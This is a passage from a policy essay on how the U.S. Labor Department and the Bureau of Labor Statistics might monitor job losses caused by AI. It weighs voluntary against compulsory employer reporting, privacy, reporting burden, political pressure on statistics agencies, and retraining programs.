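Companies are more likely to cooperate with a voluntary program, but those with the most to hide are the least likely to join. *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, published by The Conference Board, a business membership organization, acknowledges this risk. S.4476 forbids federal agencies from drawing an adverse inference about any company that does not join. The PREPARE Act tells the Labor Department to develop methods for reducing selection bias, but those methods would need some information about the companies that did not take part.

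If compulsory wage records showed employment falling faster at non-participants than at similar participants, analysts would know that the volunteers were giving too favorable a picture. Compulsory reports of AI layoffs would cover more firms, but employers would still have reasons to misstate the cause. Requiring only facts that employers already have, such as each worker's occupation, would be more sensible. Warner evidently sees room for both voluntary and compulsory reporting, since he also sponsors the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require such reports.

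Privacy is hardest to protect when analysts compare firms, because they must identify each firm to link its records. Federal statistical agencies already link such records under confidentiality laws, and researchers can use the results in secure data centers. The PREPARE Act would limit shared data to statistical use and bar its use in regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. That should make companies more willing to take part, but officials who learned that clerks in one region were losing work could not use the data to find the employer and offer help.

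The burden on employers depends on how the system is designed. The Conference Board warns that sharing data would involve a company's legal, personnel, technology and privacy staff. The Census Bureau's detailed AI survey took about 20 minutes to complete, so its 117,000 responses took about 39,000 hours in total, roughly what 20 people work in a year. Reporting an occupation for every worker each quarter would be a much larger burden at first, particularly for small firms without payroll software.

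### Who can be trusted to publish bad news

Whoever runs the system may have to announce that a favored industry is putting people out of work, or that a popular fear is unfounded. In 2025, Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, accusing her without evidence of rigging the figures. Economists on the left and right warned that interference could undermine confidence in the data. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime economist at the bureau, as commissioner. According to Axios, Matsumoto told senators that the public needs to know the agency's decisions are "driven by science rather than politics."

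The bureau would be better placed to run the alarm than the hub, which is more exposed to pressure. The hub answers to a secretary, Sonderling, who doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses, and it depends on data from companies that sell AI. Sonderling may be right, and that opinion does not prevent the hub from publishing honest figures. The bureau could publish the alarm rule and a release calendar in advance, so that a delayed or altered figure would be obvious, and let outside researchers check the confidential records.

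### Whether a warning helps without a plan

A warning six months ahead does little good if Congress then takes two years to agree on a response. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, describes such a delay from his experience building internet platforms. He is quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026): "I watched policy arrive years after the consequences did." Kelly's September 2026 bill would tax large technology companies to pay for job training and a stronger safety net before any large disruption.

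Some help can begin before a monitor raises an alarm. Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, reports that the workforce expert Rachel Lipson wants policies for early-career workers even if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be limited. Job-search support and training are useful to unemployed graduates whatever the cause of their unemployment. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) notes that the laws behind the department's existing programs do not explicitly mention AI, but the programs already pay for these services. To direct this help, a monitor only has to show who is losing work and where.

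A program reserved for people displaced by AI would need much more evidence. The PREPARE Act orders a study of such a program, which would be modeled partly on the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The study would have to propose how much evidence applicants need and whether officials could approve them provisionally. Comparing firms cannot show which people lost their jobs to AI, so eligibility would have to depend on belonging to an affected group, such as claims clerks in one state. Provisional approval would fit the layered design well because officials could offer job-search help and short courses to the whole group after an alarm, then wait for the linked records before offering longer and more expensive support.
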